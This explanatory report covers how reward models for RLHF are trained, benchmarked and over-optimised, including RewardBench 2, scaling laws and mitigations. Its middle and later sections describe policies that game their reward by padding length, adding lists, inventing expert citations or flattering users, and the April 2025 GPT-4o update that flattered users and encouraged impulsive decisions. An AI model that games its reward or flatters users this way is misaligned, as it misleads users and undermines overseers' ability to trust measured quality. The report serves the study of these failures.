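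The training data came from Arena, a service whose users compare responses from different language models. One target set contained mathematics, science and coding pairs. On held-out pairs of this kind, a small reward model (0.5 billion parameters) trained on 155,577 unweighted Arena pairs had a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. In a comparison with methods that keep only the most useful pairs, weighting had a loss of 0.578 and the best alternative had 0.619.

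Part of this advantage comes from the target set, which the unweighted model never used. The researchers therefore tried adding target pairs to the training data. For every total number of target pairs they tested, reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave the best result.

Weighting also made labels from a language model useful. Adding 110,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human-labelled pairs gave the best result of all when the pairs were weighted, but without weights it made the reward model worse than training on the human-labelled pairs alone. In most tests, weighting undid the damage from mixing in pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

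Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but developers can reuse them. Weights learned with the small model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A simple rule with 4,609 parameters, which predicts a pair's weight from vectors for its prompt and responses, also worked on pairs it was not trained on.

The target can also be a ranking of language models instead of a set of preference pairs. In one experiment, the researchers chose the weights so that ranking language models by the average reward of their responses would match the ranking by Arena's users. Across nine tests with language models held out, the median rank correlation with the users' ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Training a reward model directly on that ranking did much worse than training with the ordinary pairwise Bradley-Terry loss. All of these results measure how well the reward model predicts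 preferences or rankings, and none involves a policy trained on the reward. The weights also pull the reward model toward the preferences of whoever labelled the target set, so a few thousand judgements can determine how much the other 155,000 count.

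## How well the reward holds up in tests and under optimisation

The basic test of a reward model uses held-out pairs, which are preference pairs that the developer kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r_{\text{chosen}} > r_{\text{rejected}}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

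Guessing between two responses gives 50% accuracy. High accuracy suggests that the reward model judges responses like those in the test well, but it is weaker evidence about the responses a policy produces after thousands of training steps aimed at raising the score.

### Accuracy and its ceiling

Label errors limit how high accuracy can go. By the earlier calculation, even a reward model that always found the better response would match only about 83% of single labels, or about 92% if each test label were the majority of three. A reward model that scores about 72% agrees with a labeller as often as another labeller does. If a model scores above the ceiling, the test pairs may have leaked into its training data, or it may have learned a habit the labellers share, such as favouring long responses.

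In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries to measure how accuracy grows with scale. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. At those rates, accuracy rises by 3.3 points over the full range of data and by about 11 over the full range of model sizes. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single person.

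These rates describe one task and one set of labels. In later work, label quality sometimes mattered more than model size. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* beat an earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Gains of a point or two are also hard to measure. On 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is more than Stiennon and colleagues gained by doubling their data.

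### RewardBench 2

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so developers also use shared benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used early benchmark, covers chat, reasoning and safety. By late 2024, the best models scored above 90% on it. Leading models score about 20 points lower on the harder *RewardBench 2*.

About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots and agreed to share. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models and cut an initial set of about 3,000 to 1,865. The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. In five of the six sections, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A reward model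 that scores the correct response above each incorrect one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent, which helps explain the lower scores.

| Section | Prompts | Correct response | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then by hand |
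| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or declines as appropriate | Written criteria applied by GPT-4o, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Other responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | By hand |

The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.7 for green and −1.0 for brown would do well, because the gap between green and brown (2.7) is much larger than the gap between red and green (0.3). The overall score is a plain average of the six section scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much in total as the 495 Focus prompts.

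Here are five of the models in the published results, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
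| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the best average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of it in mathematics. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long responses, most of the top models were also scalar, while generative models did better on reasoning. The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2025, so the table shows little about how the strongest current models would do. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, supplemented a judge's instructions with a library of written criteria, reference answers and code-checking tools, and let the judge choose what to consult for each prompt. They report that this improved on ordinary judges in benchmarks, best-of-N selection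 and reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* also reports on reward models trained for the paper. The choice of starting model often mattered more than size. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Eight of the paper's 18 best reward models went through the training data twice, so the usual limit of one pass is not a firm rule.

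### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well it works for best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests of language models. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of their picks at 0.87. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

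Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, and its results are less closely linked to a reward model's benchmark score. In the PPO experiments described earlier, reward models with very different benchmark scores produced almost equally good policies, all of which improved on the starting model's average of 54.1 by about 5 to 7 points. Policies were clearly worse when the reward model had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

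*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original benchmark and the quality of the policies trained on them. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark until its scores were no longer a useful measure of quality.

Part of the explanation is reward variance, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures as half the average squared gap between the rewards of two of the policy's responses to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$:

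$$\text{Var}_y\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

The paper proves a lower limit on the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the limit. It applies whichever reward is used to measure improvement, including the true reward.

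To test the theory, the researchers treated a strong existing reward model as the true standard. They trained other reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy, and put all the rewards on a common scale. They also made an artificial reward model that kept the true order but moved the scores closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
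|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 0% from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| The true standard itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes from a small group of reward models, one of them artificial, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

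Early in training, a learned reward with high variance improved the policy faster than the true standard did. With more training, its benefit levelled off sooner and could start to reverse. High variance also can't make up for poor accuracy. In another of the paper's experiments, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it raised its scores the most, but their true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another. A developer can check the variance before training by scoring a few sampled responses to each prompt, as long as the rewards are first put on the same scale. Doubling every reward would quadruple the variance without separating good responses from bad ones any better.

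Generative reward models that judge more accurately also do not always train better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only an answer. But when the judges' preferences were used to train policies to write stories, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. Some earlier, less accurate versions of the reasoning judge also trained better policies than the final version.

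The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised fine-tuning. The model that rated the policies was also an answer-only judge, and may have shared some of the answer-only judges' preferences. A smaller check with another judge was inconclusive. *RRC* (2026) does report a similar result. It trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same small Llama model and the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but its scores were less suitable for reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that training it to compare responses didn't prepare it to produce well-spaced scores.

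### Over-optimisation

A fall like the one from 803 to 501 is typical of over-optimisation. An accuracy test averages over ordinary responses, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. Every score contains some error, and the highest scores are more likely than others to be too high. The errors are largest for responses unlike any that labellers ranked, because no label has corrected them.

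Suppose that one in 100,000 of the initial policy's responses cites a made-up expert, and that the reward model scores these responses much too high. A dataset of 60,000 comparisons contains 120,000 responses, so it would include about one such response, and an accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Best-of-64 sampling makes any response at most 64 times as likely, so at most 0.064% of responses would cite a made-up expert. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each time the policy cites a made-up expert, the update makes it more likely to do so again.

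Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the reward became anti-correlated with human preference. When ROUGE, an older word-overlap measure, was optimised instead, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

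### How far a policy can go

Repeating this experiment many times with people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

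They measured the policy's distance from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With coefficients $a$ and $b$ that depend on the method and the reward model, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

In both formulas, $a$ describes how fast the policy improves and $b$ how fast errors in the proxy reduce that improvement. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, with a gain of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

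The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling needs no measurement. Rank the policy's possible responses by reward, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest. A single response is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $N$ has a rank of $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

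For $N = 64$, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. The last column below uses made-up coefficients, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$:

| $N$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Sampling 64 gives 92% of that gain. Sampling 60,000 gives almost the same gain as sampling 64, but takes over 900 times as many responses.

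Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with $N$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from the reward but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so it didn't over-optimise sooner.

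Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL of 10 is extreme for best-of-N but may be modest for PPO. Compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Ordinary noise explains some of the shortfall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves, the real part of any gain in the proxy score is:

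$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise and true quality have equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it. Because the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had other errors, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual.

The formulas leave open how far a policy can safely go with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified case in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed:

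$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. Beyond a KL of about $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. If $p$ is 1, this threshold is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

The experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N sampling, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the strongly diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The experiments used only best-of-N sampling and a calculation that approximates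 the ideal result of reinforcement learning, without running reinforcement learning itself.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements.

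All these experiments use a model as the standard, so they measure only how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. If the gold model scored flattery highly, a policy that learned to flatter would count as a success. Detecting faults that the labellers themselves reward requires other evidence.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on small changes to summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits. The model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edits made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the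 time.

The training data can explain this bias. A longer summary usually covers more of the post, so labellers often have a good reason to choose it. The reward model then learns to favour longer summaries even when the extra words add nothing. The policies also learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced people's preference for the policies' summaries over human-written ones by about 5 points, although the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

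Formatting, like the polite opening phrase mentioned earlier, can raise the reward because stronger models happen to use it. If responses with bullet points win 60% of comparisons for this reason, the reward model can lower its loss by adding $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, to their scores. A policy can then gain about 0.4 by turning any answer into a list, even where a list is unsuitable, such as in a letter of condolence.

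Flattery is harder to remove because people often prefer it. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward it. Collecting more labels from the same people won't correct this, and a held-out test won't reveal it, because both sets of labels contain the same preference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

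The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

A made-up example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for the primary reward and 0.2 for user feedback, the honest response wins by 0.84 to 0.48. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6 while both reward models stay the same, the flattering response wins by 0.64 to 0.52.

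The company released the update after standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial that asks users what they like misses the same problems as a reward trained on what users like. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

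OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

### The KL penalty

The most common protection against over-optimisation is the KL penalty introduced at the beginning of this report. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it keeps responses similar to those the reward model has seen and discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of response.

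The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, determines how much an error in the reward matters. If training finds the ideal balance, the final policy is:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. A response whose reward is 0.5 too high becomes $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times too likely relative to the others. That is a factor of 2.7 if $\beta$ is 0.5, but 148 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

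In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on whether a penalty or an earlier stop had limited the movement. The penalty did let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between predicted and actual quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it suggests that the penalty lets a developer control how far the policy moves without improving the direction. As a rough guide to the distance, the result by Aouad and colleagues implies that doubling the number of comparisons increases the useful KL by about 0.7.

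KL divergence also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose the initial policy opens 5% of its responses with a compliment. If a new policy always does so but is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. Best-of-64 sampling, which can improve responses a great deal, has about the same KL divergence, so a limit that allows that improvement also allows the compliments.

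### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models, like the group used earlier to find uncertain prompts. The developer combines their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. Suppose three reward models give one response 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The first response has the higher average, 1.1 against 0.9, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 0.8 against −0.5. Using the lowest score steers the policy away from responses on which the reward models disagree, which are often unusual.

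Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and similar methods reduced over-optimisation. In one of these, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same labels tend to share mistakes, such as scoring long responses too highly, and taking the lowest score doesn't correct these. An ensemble of three also needs three forward passes for each response. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ensembles may also help because several reward models are less likely to all give a policy's responses nearly equal scores.

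### Debiased data

Developers can also try to remove a known bias from the preference data. If the longer response wins in 60 out of 100 pairs, dropping 20 of those 60 pairs leaves an even split, and length alone no longer predicts the winner. But in some of the dropped pairs, the longer response won because it was more complete, so the reward model also loses good examples. Instructions can help during labelling, such as the rule in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. Developers can also add pairs in which the better response is shorter, like the pairs with improved summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used for testing.

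The available evidence on correcting for length is discouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective, which changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The correction changed the objective, not the data, and the method had no separate reward model, so balanced data might do better. However, once length no longer raises the reward, a policy under the same optimisation pressure may exploit another error. The paper also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so a larger model may help.

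Debiasing a reward model requires knowing which biases to look for. A developer can count words and bullet points, but it is much harder to measure whether a response agrees with the user because the user is right or because agreement is pleasant.

### New rankings of the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy is to collect labels for the responses the policy has started to produce. If the policy begins to cite made-up experts, those citations will appear in the next batch of comparisons, and labellers can mark them down. Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive reward models in a cycle of this kind.

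Bai and colleagues tested whether their weekly retraining helped only because it added more data. They compared two datasets of equal size, one containing only older comparisons and the other split evenly between older and newer ones. People preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's responses change.

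The accuracy figures above from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggest that the training data should include some older or outside responses. Compared with taking every training pair from the policy, taking a quarter from elsewhere lowered accuracy on the policy's own responses by only 0.4 points and raised accuracy on other models' responses by 10.2 points.

New responses need new judgements from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy produced new pairs throughout training, but an unchanged judge decided them all, and the policy trained on the reasoning judge still got worse. Having people or a different judge check a sample of the new pairs could have revealed the decline.

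Because human labels take weeks to arrive, many developers use LLM judges or user feedback between rounds of human labelling. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its release, each with new training. The April 2025 update used plentiful, recent thumbs-up data, but such feedback can favour agreeable answers.
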